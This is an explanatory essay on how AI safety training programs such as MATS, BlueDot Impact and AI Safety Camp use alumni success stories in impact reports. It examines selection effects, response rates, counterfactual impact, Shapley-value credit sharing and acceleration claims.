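# Alumni success stories as evidence in AI safety training programs' impact reports

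## How do AI safety training programs use alumni stories?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Since about 2018, a growing number of organizations have trained newcomers to the field through online courses, research camps and paid fellowships. This training is a form of *field-building*, work that increases the number or skill of people working on a problem. Most of what a training program achieves comes from the work its participants do after it ends. Programs describe these achievements publicly in *impact reports*, a term that covers annual reviews, analyses of alumni careers, and fundraising appeals that make the same claims. Most impact reports contain some numbers. Many also contain *alumni stories*, in which the program presents one past participant's career, or quotations from that person, as a sign of its value.

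Defenders of using these stories as evidence argue that a few exceptional alumni may account for most of a program's value, so their stories are the main thing to know about it. Critics answer that programs choose which stories to tell, and that a story cannot show what the person would have done without the program.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs aspiring researchers with established ones from companies and institutes such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the fellowship takes 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS offered its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and by then counted 631 alumni.

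BlueDot Impact teaches many more people, for much less time. Its free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity take 25 to 40 hours each. It also runs in-person programs and gives grants to people changing careers. According to its *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken the courses, and the organization has raised $71 million.

AI Safety Camp has far fewer resources. Participants work online in small teams for three months a year (January to April in 2026), each team on a project proposed by its leader. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* had 27 public projects, and participants were asked to commit ten hours a week. The 2024 edition had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to the organizers' report, *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

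Funders are the most obvious readers of an impact report. In early 2026, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal by camp organizer Remmelt Ellen, asked donors for between $20,000 and $90,000. It opened with a commentator's endorsement, then cited the camp's "track record of enabling careers in AI Safety." Applicants read the same material. MATS put quotations from two heads of research organizations near the top of its call for summer 2026 fellows. Employers are the third audience. BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that hiring managers at the major AI companies recruit from its community.

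Funders read alumni stories to learn what their money changed, while applicants want to know what is likely to happen to people like them. Employers may only want to know whether the alumni are capable, so it hardly matters to them whether the program made them capable or selected people who already were.

### A made-up program

Suppose a program called Harbor has trained 200 people. It surveys all of them and 80 answer, a *response rate* of 40%. Of those 80, 60 now work in AI safety, so Harbor can truthfully write that 75% of respondents do. But the *denominator*, the total number of people Harbor trained, is 200. The survey alone shows only that the share of all alumni working in AI safety is between 30% and 90%. It is 30% (60 out of 200) if none of the 120 alumni who didn't answer work in the field, and 90% (180 out of 200) if all of them do.

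Harbor also asks whether the program made the difference, and 40 of the 60 say yes. This is *self-report*, a participant's own statement about what the program did for them. An honest answer can still be wrong, because participants can't observe what would have happened to them without the program. Harbor wants to know its *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If 45 of the 60 would have found such work anyway, Harbor's counterfactual impact is 15 careers, plus any time it saved the other 45.

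*Selection effects* are differences in outcomes caused by who got in, who answered the survey or whom the report quotes, rather than by the program. Suppose Harbor chose its 200 participants from 2,000 applicants and favored people already partway into the field. Suppose also that alumni with good jobs were more likely to return the survey, and that the person writing the report picked the two most striking careers to describe. Harbor could then look very effective even if it taught its participants nothing.

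### The forms a story takes

Stories that name the alum are the easiest to check. In its appeal for the 11th camp, AI Safety Camp quoted Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, so a skeptical donor could look up the lab or write to Gil. Gil guessed in January 2025 that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come "at least 1 year later", and that European AI standards then close to completion would have been a good deal weaker.

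BlueDot Impact's report on 2023 has a section called "Stories" made up of three quotations from graduates, without their names, jobs or dates. BlueDot introduced them as testimonials "to illustrate the value they received from the courses." One graduate said they could now keep up with experts in conversations about AI governance. Another had found a collaborator through the course's chat channel, and the third had made contacts and met some of them at conferences. None of the three mentions getting a job. The quotations also contain no criticism, although people criticize more freely when they are anonymous.

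A third kind of story is about an organization that an alumnus founded. MATS often tells these stories, with Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval among its examples. They focus less on the person, and readers tend to credit the program with everything the organization has done since. More than one program can also tell the same story. Both MATS and AI Safety Camp, for example, mention the founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

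The last way programs use alumni stories is to reduce them to a list of employers, keeping only where people ended up. AI Safety Camp's unusually detailed list covers 30 organizations and gives a count for each, including two interns at one university center and a single contract at Anthropic. The organizers add that these are "just the positions we know about." The list omits the total number of participants. The first eight camps had 251 participants and the ninth had 159, so the several dozen positions come from a pool of more than 400 people.

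Many lists also omit how many graduates went to each employer. BlueDot Impact mentions Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its graduates' employers. GovAI, an AI governance research center with its own fellowships, named Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as destinations in its 2025 annual report. Such a list looks impressive, but it establishes only that at least one person went to each place, which is a very weak claim for a program with 10,000 alumni.

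### The 2024 MATS analysis

MATS published the fullest example of stories and statistics side by side. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in all. MATS stated the number of responses and the response rate in its opening lines. A 2026 audit of 17 programs found only two that published a response rate.

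Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or keeping them from doing damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The two groups add up to the headline figure of 78%, or about 56 people.

Quotations appear throughout the document, all of them unnamed, although a few mention an organization and so nearly identify the speaker. MATS labels them in different ways. It calls its six descriptions of current work "representative" without explaining how it chose them, but the label fits the survey results reasonably well. Five of the six respondents (83%) describe work connected with AI safety, close to the survey's 78%. The sixth is a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thinks about alignment in spare time. The six are therefore representative of the people who answered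 the survey, but not necessarily of all 157 alumni.

MATS labels its stories about founders "a selection". They came from a question in which MATS invited alumni to report any other impactful outcomes, gave founding an organization as an example, and warned that it expected most people to leave the question blank. Sixteen people answered, three of them with two outcomes each, for a total of 19 outcomes. MATS printed seven, four of which were new organizations. This is a reasonable way to find rare events, but a reader skimming from the "representative" list to the "selection" could miss the change from ordinary alumni to outliers, because only a word or two marks it.

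MATS also asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes they reported. Many answered no. MATS printed seven of the other replies, some of them awkward for a document that ends with a request for donations. One person found the experience "slightly negative" overall and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another had strained relations with a doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Elsewhere in the analysis, an alumnus describes years of applying for safety jobs and growing doubts about being of any use. MATS chose these comments, as it chose the praise, so a reader can't tell how common such views were. But they do show that MATS didn't publish only good news.

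MATS first reported that 7% of its alumni worked on AI capabilities, and it listed five people. Many people in AI safety think this work, which makes AI systems more powerful, adds to the danger. MATS later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Two of the five had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, the cutoff for the analysis, and another two had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting the two late answers would give three in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because it had also left out several other alumni who answered late.

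The rule seems fair, but the figure fell by a factor of five even though nobody's career changed. Small numbers are this sensitive to changes in the denominator or the cutoff.

MATS kept all three job descriptions in the text "for full transparency", and they are perhaps the most useful quotations in the analysis. Two of the jobs were at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those also included alignment work. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. Because MATS printed every case in the category, readers don't have to worry about selective quotation and can judge for themselves whether "capabilities" is the right word for each.

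### Pages, podcasts and a list of anecdotes

Other programs publish their stories separately from any survey. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* consists of twelve short testimonials, one longer profile, and a list of 27 named alumni with their employers. Only a few of the testimonials concern careers. One fellow thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without ERA, while others praise the mentoring or the people. The 27 alumni are fewer than one in seven of the fellows, and ERA presents them as a spotlight on some of its alumni, so the list gives only a minimum count and little information about the other fellows. Naming alumni does let readers catch errors. According to the profile, Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, moved from the Centre for the Governance of AI to Microsoft, but the list still places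 her at the Centre.

BlueDot has also run an interview podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, since 2025. In its five episodes, named guests describe how they entered the field, including one who received 700 job rejections. It is unclear whether these are alumni stories, because the episode listing does not present the guests as graduates of BlueDot's courses, and one of them, Ryan Kidd, is co-executive director of MATS.

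AI Safety Camp collects stories more casually. A researcher at Apollo Research commented on one of its funding appeals that the sixth camp had brought him into the field. An organizer thanked him and promised to add the comment to "our list of anecdotes". In the same reply, the organizer invited people to share setbacks and bad experiences, and hoped that a survey the camp had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research would give a fuller picture. The invitation is to the camp's credit, but a public thread about whether the camp will survive is an awkward place to complain about it. The exchange also revealed alumni at Apollo whom the organizers had missed, which suggests that informal lists can undercount successes as well as failures.

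### Illustrating a result and standing in for one

An impact report can use an alumni story to illustrate a result that the program has shown by other means, or it can use the story in place of such a result. To tell which, a reader can remove the story and check whether any supported claim is left.

In the MATS analysis, 82% of respondents rated their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value. One alumnus then describes learning about the field as "an osmosis process" of seminars, peers and conversations at parties. The 82% figure rests on the survey alone, but the quotation gives some idea of how peers help, which a percentage can't show.

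BlueDot's 2023 report contains almost nothing about the benefit to students beyond three quotations and a remark that graduates include people at major AI companies, universities and governments. BlueDot called the quotations an illustration. The report's figures cover the number of graduates and the running of the courses, such as how long it took to move a student between groups and how often a new course could start. It gives no rate for what graduates learned or did next.

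Programs can use the same alumni example to illustrate a statistic or present it without one. Kidd, appealing to donors for MATS's 2026 programs, wrote that 10% of alumni from before 2025 had founded AI safety organizations or teams, and gave Apollo and Timaeus as examples. These examples illustrate what the 10% includes, though they are among the best-known cases and probably make the rest look more impressive than they are. When MATS announced a new residency in August 2026, it wrote that its researchers had "founded organizations including Apollo Research and Resolution", without giving a rate.

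Both organizations now lead with percentages, but their detailed reports are less current. MATS was working on an updated impact analysis in 2026, but none seems to have come out by early December. MATS states on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but does not give the kind of detail about method that made its 2024 analysis possible to check. BlueDot Impact's blog posts from April to November 2026 include no newer impact report. BlueDot states on its home page that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but does not define such a role there or describe how it counted.

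The 25% figure needs at least as much explanation as any alumni story. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people worldwide work full time on making AI go well. Unless nearly all of them are BlueDot alumni, either the 25% describes only some of its classes, or "impactful roles" includes much more than full-time work on AI safety.

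## Are the people in the stories typical?

In March 2026, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a funder whose grantees include MATS and BlueDot Impact, argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that more people should take up field-building. The piece includes testimonials from nine people who work in AI safety. Bergal calls them "to some extent cherry-picked" and says they are meant to give a flavor of what the funder has seen, not to show accurately how people usually enter the field.

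Bergal also reports choosing nine people who started in AI safety within the past five years and now do work that Bergal considers at least somewhat visibly impactful. This excluded anyone who tried the field and gave up. Two of the nine work at Coefficient Giving itself, and three came through the student AI safety scene at Harvard.

Few programs are this frank about their stories, and Bergal's post also includes survey results that readers can compare with the testimonials. Three of the nine testimonials mention MATS. Marius Hobbhahn developed the plan for Apollo Research there, Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood Research and stayed on, and Ryan Kidd attended the pilot program and now runs MATS. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers. Only six of them (2%) named MATS, and five named the online version of AI Safety Fundamentals,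 a course that BlueDot came to run.

The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because it's easier for a program to feature in someone's story than to be one of their top four influences. Kidd ranked seven influences for Bergal, and MATS came fifth (for its reading group) and seventh (for its research phase), so the survey wouldn't have counted Kidd's story for MATS. Kaufman credited an internship at Redwood, which MATS provided. By the survey's standard, perhaps one or two of the nine testimonials count for MATS, which is still 11% to 22%, compared with 2% in the survey.

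University groups are overrepresented too. Six of the nine people credited a group or community at their university, compared with 25% of survey respondents. University groups still come up more often than MATS in both the testimonials and the survey. The testimonials give a decent idea of what draws people into AI safety, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common each influence is.

The survey also has weaknesses. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS only began in the winter of 2021–22. MATS now has about four times as many alumni as it did after the summer of 2023, so a new survey would probably find more people who credit it. Recruitment was also ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, and Bergal warns that knowing who ran the survey may have primed respondents to think of Coefficient Giving's grantees. If anything, the recruitment and priming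 problems probably make the figure for MATS too high.

More importantly, the 2% doesn't measure how often MATS participants succeed, because Coefficient Giving surveyed people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had led them there. To learn whether the people in MATS's stories are typical, one would have to find out what everyone who attended MATS went on to do.

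### Why three good stories prove so little

Suppose a program has 100 alumni and wants three success stories for its impact report. Its chance of finding them depends on how likely each alum is to succeed. The table compares a weak program, a middling one and a strong one, assuming one alum's success doesn't affect another's.

| Each alum's chance of success | Chance of at least three successes among 100 alumni | Chance that three alumni picked at random all succeeded |
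| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 58% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 8% | 99% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 1 in 125 |

The weak program can find three success stories for its report more often than not, and the other two programs almost always can. Three chosen stories are therefore very little evidence, because they are only about 1.7 times as likely to come from the strong program as from the weak one. If the program had picked three alumni at random and all three had turned out to be successes, the same stories would be about 300 times as likely to come from the strong program.

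Programs understandably don't pick alumni at random. If they did, about half the time even the strong program would draw three people with no success to report.

The problem gets worse as programs grow. A program with 10,000 alumni, roughly the number who have taken BlueDot's courses, would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least three successes even if only one person in a thousand succeeded. A lack of good stories would be much more informative, because a program with 100 alumni and a success rate of 8% has only about a 1% chance of finding fewer than three.

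People who work in the field can also get a skewed impression from the alumni they meet. In early 2024, when AI Safety Camp warned that it might have to close for lack of funding, a researcher at Apollo replied that four of the six people on one team there had probably been through a camp. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, mentioned one recent participant who regretted joining, but she regularly met alumni who said how useful it had been. Both accounts were probably accurate, but alumni who lost interest in AI safety don't work at Apollo, and an organizer is less likely to run into them.

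### AI Safety Camp's alumni, counted

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which AI Safety Camp commissioned, names successful alumni but also gives the size of the group they came from.

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 responses, a response rate of about 10% (MATS got 46% in its 2024 analysis). Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, Arb also looked into the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose those camps because they were all online and took place long enough ago for later research to have appeared.

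Of those 101 people, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb treated this as an optimistic estimate of how many researchers the camp had produced. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, it found eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

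In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight said it had nudged them toward something they were already heading for. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the share falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%.

The same camp has a success rate of 1.6%, 7.9%, 16.7% or 20.8%, depending on who is counted. Arb trusted the 7.9% most and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp turns 5% to 10% of its participants into AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. That seems sensible, because the 1.6% is accurate only if the survey reached every person whose career the camp changed, and the 20.8% includes people who were already doing AI research. But the 7.9% depends on someone's judgment of what is plausible, and a count of publications misses people who went into policy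 or do unpublished work at a company.

The cost estimates vary almost as much. Arb assumed that a camp has 100 participants and costs between $60,000 and $300,000. Each new researcher then costs $6,000 if the camp costs the least and 10% of participants become researchers, or $60,000 if it costs the most and 5% do. Arb's summary gives a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000, which AI Safety Camp quoted in a funding appeal. If Arb had used the 1.6%, the cost per researcher would have been roughly $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that grants for people to train themselves in AI safety averaged $53,000 a year.

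Arb's report improves most on the usual alumni story by naming both a representative alum and the most impactful one from each of its two sources. From the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, Arb chose Gavin Leech, then a PhD student in AI at the University of Bristol, as representative and Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo, as the most impactful. From the eight people in the tracking exercise, it chose Fabien Roger of Redwood Research as representative and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI as the most impactful. Arb also mentioned Michael Pokorny, who had moved from Google to OpenAI's alignment team, but said that the camp had probably played a smaller part in his career.

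A reader can tell from these labels which stories are exceptional, but even the representative alumni are typical only of the participants who succeeded. Roger is typical of eight people out of 101. Just over half of the 101 had no publication in AI or AI safety, so a story about a typical participant would describe someone whose time at the camp led to little public work.

Leech is also an awkward choice because he co-founded Arb. Both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and the camp's list of alumni successes includes "Arb (2 founders)". The report discloses the connection. According to Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, Leech stepped aside and appointed Sam Holton, who had no ties to the camp, as the main evaluator. Arb's directors and the organizers could comment on the report before publication. Ellen thought all this was reason enough to be somewhat skeptical of the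 report.

The conflict of interest matters more for some figures than for others. Anyone with the list of participants could check the count of 21 people who began publishing, but a friendly evaluator might be quicker than a hostile one to call a change of direction "plausible". Still, Holton reported expecting to find that virtually everyone had been heading into AI safety anyway, and being surprised by several clear exceptions.

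### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot has made a similar count. In 2022, the people who now run it offered 342 applicants a place on an online course in AI alignment. In 2024, they looked up each applicant online and sent out a survey. BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%) were doing so more or less full time in 2024.

That is an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot didn't claim to have caused all of it. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no plans, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be in the field without the course.

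Twenty people is 5.8% of the cohort, which is close to Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp. The two programs are very different and the counts used different methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But neither count is evidence that a person who owes their career to the program is typical. At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of the 20.

BlueDot's denominator is in one way stricter than most, because it includes everyone who was offered a place. But this also means some of the 123 successes may be people who barely took the course, since BlueDot admits that in 2022 it had "no idea" who was doing the reading or attending each session.

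Even an accurate count describes only the cohort it was based on, so a story that was typical in 2021 could still mislead someone who is applying now. BlueDot has rebuilt its courses since 2022 and expects the current ones to have more impact than that year's version did. AI Safety Camp may have declined. One person who evaluated it for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, felt good about the fund's grants to the early camps but thought the project leaders in a later one were markedly weaker.

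### What if a few alumni matter most?

All these counts give every new researcher equal weight. Defenders of alumni stories reject this because they think impact is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most of the total value comes from a few people.

Both critics and defenders of AI Safety Camp have used this argument. In the 2024 discussion of whether to fund the camp, a critic objected that Arb had counted researchers when it should have added up the value of their research. Linsefors agreed that the heavy tail was important, and said that the camp did have some very successful alumni and that having none would have been "a major strike against AISC." But Linsefors was less certain how far those people would have succeeded without the camp, and had asked Arb to interview them for a second report.

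A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, another training program, made the case more strongly in 2026. The commenter said a cohort of 15 is run mostly for the best three participants, who they expect will often have more impact than the other 12 combined, though they called this estimate rough and vague. They said the program takes all 15 because it can't be sure in advance who the best three will be and because extra places are cheap.

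Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the impact, which would make that person worth about 59 ordinary participants. This is a far more extreme claim than three people matching the other 12 combined, where each of the three is worth about four ordinary participants. Counting participants is crude but still useful when the differences are that small. It is nearly pointless if one person matches the other 59, and the program's whole value may then depend on one story.

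There's little evidence about which of these is closer to the truth for AI safety alumni. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance in general, found that large differences are common and somewhat predictable. But doing the review made its authors slightly less confident that extreme differences in expected performance are widespread, and they thought that common arguments for such differences are often too quick.

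Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programs in 2026, replied that a heavy tail could count against the programs. If most of the impact comes from the most impressive applicants, it comes from the people most likely to have found a job in AI safety without help. The program may then make the most difference to applicants it only just accepted, even though each of them achieves less.

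I think this reply is right about what to measure, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose Harbor, the made-up program from earlier, raises an ordinary participant's chance of entering the field from 10% to 60%, and a star's chance only from 90% to 95%. Harbor then adds half an ordinary career through the ordinary participant. Through the star, it adds a fifth of an ordinary career if the star is worth four ordinary researchers, and almost three if the star is worth 59. So if stars are worth enough, a small effect on their chances can matter more than a large effect on an ordinary participant's, but the program must have some effect on them.

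The reply also assumes that the people who end up in the tail looked best when they applied. Thomas-Walters's own audit gives some reason to doubt this. It cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which the two who later did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If programs often admit applicants who don't stand out but later excel, it is less clear that those people would have succeeded without the program.

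A few alumni can also do a disproportionate amount of harm. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can empower people who make things worse, and cites the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a substantial harm. Bergal still thinks the good has outweighed the bad. But anyone who argues that one brilliant alum can justify a program should also look for alumni who did serious harm, and accept that even one could be enough to condemn it.

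To support the heavy-tail defense, a program would have to assess everyone in a cohort, perhaps by asking outside experts to rate their work, and show how much of the cohort's total impact came from the top few. It would also have to show that it had changed what those few people did. Skeptics would need to show that the top alumni already stood out as applicants, and that equally promising people who never attended did about as well. Comparing people just above and just below the admission cutoff wouldn't be enough for either side, because the strongest applicants are usually well above it.

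## Did the program cause the career in the story?

The heavy-tail defense depends on successes like Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo. In its 2024 analysis, MATS printed the claim that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo. In 2024 its organizers counted six camp alumni working there, including both co-founders.

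Hobbhahn gave a longer account in 2026 for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In his first week of university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start safety research on the side. He had been moving toward AI safety for years before he got to MATS.

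He still says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he found some of Apollo's first members and had time to develop a research agenda. But he also credits personal grants, which meant he didn't have to worry about money or a stable career. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, including his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to try even though Apollo might fail. Philanthropic funders then provided the starting capital. AI Safety Camp isn't on his list of the most important influences.

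The camp can more plausibly claim credit for Lucius Bushnaq's career, because he knows of no other formal program that could have brought him into the field. His research project from the camp still influences Apollo's work. Both points are about one researcher and a line of research, so they don't conflict with Hobbhahn's claim about how Apollo began.

Hobbhahn can judge better than anyone whether he would have founded Apollo without MATS, but even he can only guess. He was already doing funded safety research and might have started something similar a year or two later. He founded Apollo because he thought nobody was testing AI models for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals, but someone else might have started that work. The claim that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS is therefore easier to believe than the claim that nobody would be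 doing Apollo's work, which is the one that matters to a donor.

### Four causes, each with all the credit

Suppose MATS, the personal grants, the encouragement and the starting capital were all necessary for Apollo to exist. Each then has a counterfactual impact of one whole Apollo, and the four credits add up to 400%. This can happen without anyone exaggerating, because each calculation removes one contributor and leaves the others in place, so the results don't have to add up to 100%.

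The counterfactual impacts of individual programs can also add up to less than their combined impact. If a researcher attended two programs and either alone would have been enough to lead to their career, removing just one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends a method from game theory in which the shares of credit always add up to exactly the total. It treats the four contributors as arriving one at a time and credits each with the value it adds on arrival. The first three add nothing, because Apollo needs all four, and the last adds all of Apollo's value. Each contributor comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so its average over all the orders, called its *Shapley value*, is a quarter of the credit. In the example of the two programs, whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each averages a half.

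MATS's share of a quarter depends on who is counted as a contributor. Hobbhahn was surely necessary too, and adding him reduces everyone's share to a fifth. If the encouragement came from four people and Apollo needed all of them, there are eight contributors, and MATS's share falls to an eighth even though it did nothing differently. It is also unclear whether to count Hubinger separately, since MATS could fairly count his encouragement as part of what it provided.

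The choice of method affects how much a result appears to cost. In one of Sempere's examples, saving a life requires four contributors, who each spend $5,000. Each can truthfully report saving a life for $5,000, although the total cost was $20,000. A donor who adds up the careers in several training programs' impact reports can similarly underestimate the cost per career, because more than one program may have helped produce the same career.

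But a donor deciding what to fund next can also go wrong by using Shapley values. Suppose an organization like Apollo is worth $8 million to donors, and each of its four inputs costs $3 million. Paying $12 million for all four would be a bad deal, but if other people have already paid for three, the last $3 million buys something worth $8 million. A donor using Shapley values would credit that $3 million with only a quarter of the value, $2 million, and wrongly refuse to give it. Counterfactual impact is the better basis for a decision when everyone else's choices are settled, though Shapley values are still better for dividing credit for the past.

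### How often do programs share an alum?

For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS and the GovAI and ERA fellowships. Of these participants, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. Nine people had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, in either direction.

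At least two programs could present each of those 139 people as a success story. Clay thinks people are less likely to list their less prestigious programs on LinkedIn, so the true share is probably higher. The count also leaves out other kinds of help, such as the grants and encouragement in Hobbhahn's account. But attending two programs doesn't prove that both made a difference. One person who did both the camp and MATS wrote in 2024 that the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, but less than MATS had. They guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper.

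Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit dates Clay's work to January 2024, which looks about two years too early. MATS had roughly 157 alumni from its first four programs and another 63 participants that winter, or about 220 people in total. Clay found 218 MATS profiles, which would be nearly all of them, yet Clay estimated that the dataset covered only a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter compared the 218 with a MATS figure of 446 alumni, which fits Clay's estimate and suggests a date around the end of 2025.

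Clay asked for help in finding out how many people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship, and Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had taken this up. The date of Clay's request matters a little, because this finding is less damning if the request was months old rather than years old.

### What the MATS alumni said

In the 2024 survey, MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything, so the 78% presumably refers to those 49 or so people, about 38 of whom gave one of these answers.

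"Possibly" and "probably" are very different answers, and MATS didn't report them separately. If all 38 people meant a 20% chance that their publication wouldn't have happened, MATS was responsible for about eight publications. If they all meant 80%, it was responsible for about 30.

The question was also about a particular publication. A fellow who wrote a paper on a mentor's idea at MATS can be almost certain that the paper wouldn't exist without the program, but might have written a different one elsewhere. The most common publications were posts on the online forum LessWrong, and people can post there without joining a fellowship. So the 78% is decent evidence that MATS affected what its alumni produced, but weak evidence that it made them researchers.

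Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are more informative because they include an amount of time. But they come from about five and seven people, if the percentages again refer to those who had published, and they concern publications, not jobs. The two percentages can't be added to the 78%, because the total would be 102%.

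One of the answers that MATS published shows how hard such questions are. An alum who had organized two conferences said that probably no version of this work would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may have referred to different conferences, but that would explain only two of the three incompatible answers.

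MATS also found that 30% of alumni say they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but alumni who didn't need the stipend may still have needed the program. Some may have been willing to go unpaid because they saw no other way into the field, and others because they had savings.

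MATS later surveyed alumni about how the program had helped them and got 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that the answers were subjective views, not controlled estimates. Skills can make a person more useful in any job, but a better résumé or reference may only help one applicant beat another. In that case, the alum is right that MATS helped, but AI safety as a whole gains less than the alum does.

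### Getting there sooner

Ryan Kidd responded to the audit by saying that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. This is *acceleration*, reaching an outcome sooner than without the program. This goal explains why MATS picks the strongest applicants, even though many of them would probably succeed without it. Kidd also argued that these applicants would take a job straight away if they could get one, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job.

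This is a reasonable defense, and some alumni of other programs describe their careers this way. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving says that a career grant and GovAI's fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. Catherine Brewer, also of Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved about six months.

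Kidd's own examples are less clear. He said Sara Price, now at Anthropic, was hired because of MATS, and he quoted Hobbhahn's claim about Apollo. Both are claims that something would not have happened at all. Only his third example is about speed. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, said that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year." "We" seems to mean Hoogland's team, so readers still have to work out how much of the speedup to credit to MATS.

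Kidd is probably right that his fellows had no better offer when they joined, but that doesn't show how long they would have waited for one. If a fellow would have found a similar job by the end of the program anyway, the program didn't get them into that work any sooner, though it may have made them better at it.

Starting an AI safety career sooner is worth much more if the work matters for only a few years than if the field needs researchers for decades. Six months is under 2% of a 30-year career. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, and if only the next three years matter, six months is a sixth of the useful work a person can do.

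Thomas-Walters replied that acceleration is easier to check than other counterfactual claims, because researchers can measure how long participants take to get their first job in the field and compare that with similar people who didn't attend. The measurement has to start when the program makes its admissions decisions, because starting at graduation would leave out the months participants spend in the program. The comparison also has to include people who haven't found a job yet. Otherwise, a group in which only a few people find jobs, but do so quickly, will look fast.

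### Would someone else have done the job?

Even if a program gets someone a job, the field may not gain much. Thomas-Walters proposes asking whether the person would have got there anyway and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If either answer is yes, the program has not added to the field.

Most alumni stories address at most whether the person would have got the job without the program. Price may well owe the job at Anthropic to MATS, but what AI safety gained also depends on whom Anthropic would have hired instead. If that candidate would have done 90% as much good in the job, the gain from hiring Price is 10% of the good Price does there. But if the candidate went on to a safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field has still gained a researcher.

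Sempere gives an extreme example in which several equally qualified people apply for one job and have nothing else to do. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because any of the others could take the job. With three applicants, the employer gets 75% of the credit by Shapley value, and each applicant gets about 8%. A program that trains a fourth applicant doesn't increase the amount of work that gets done.

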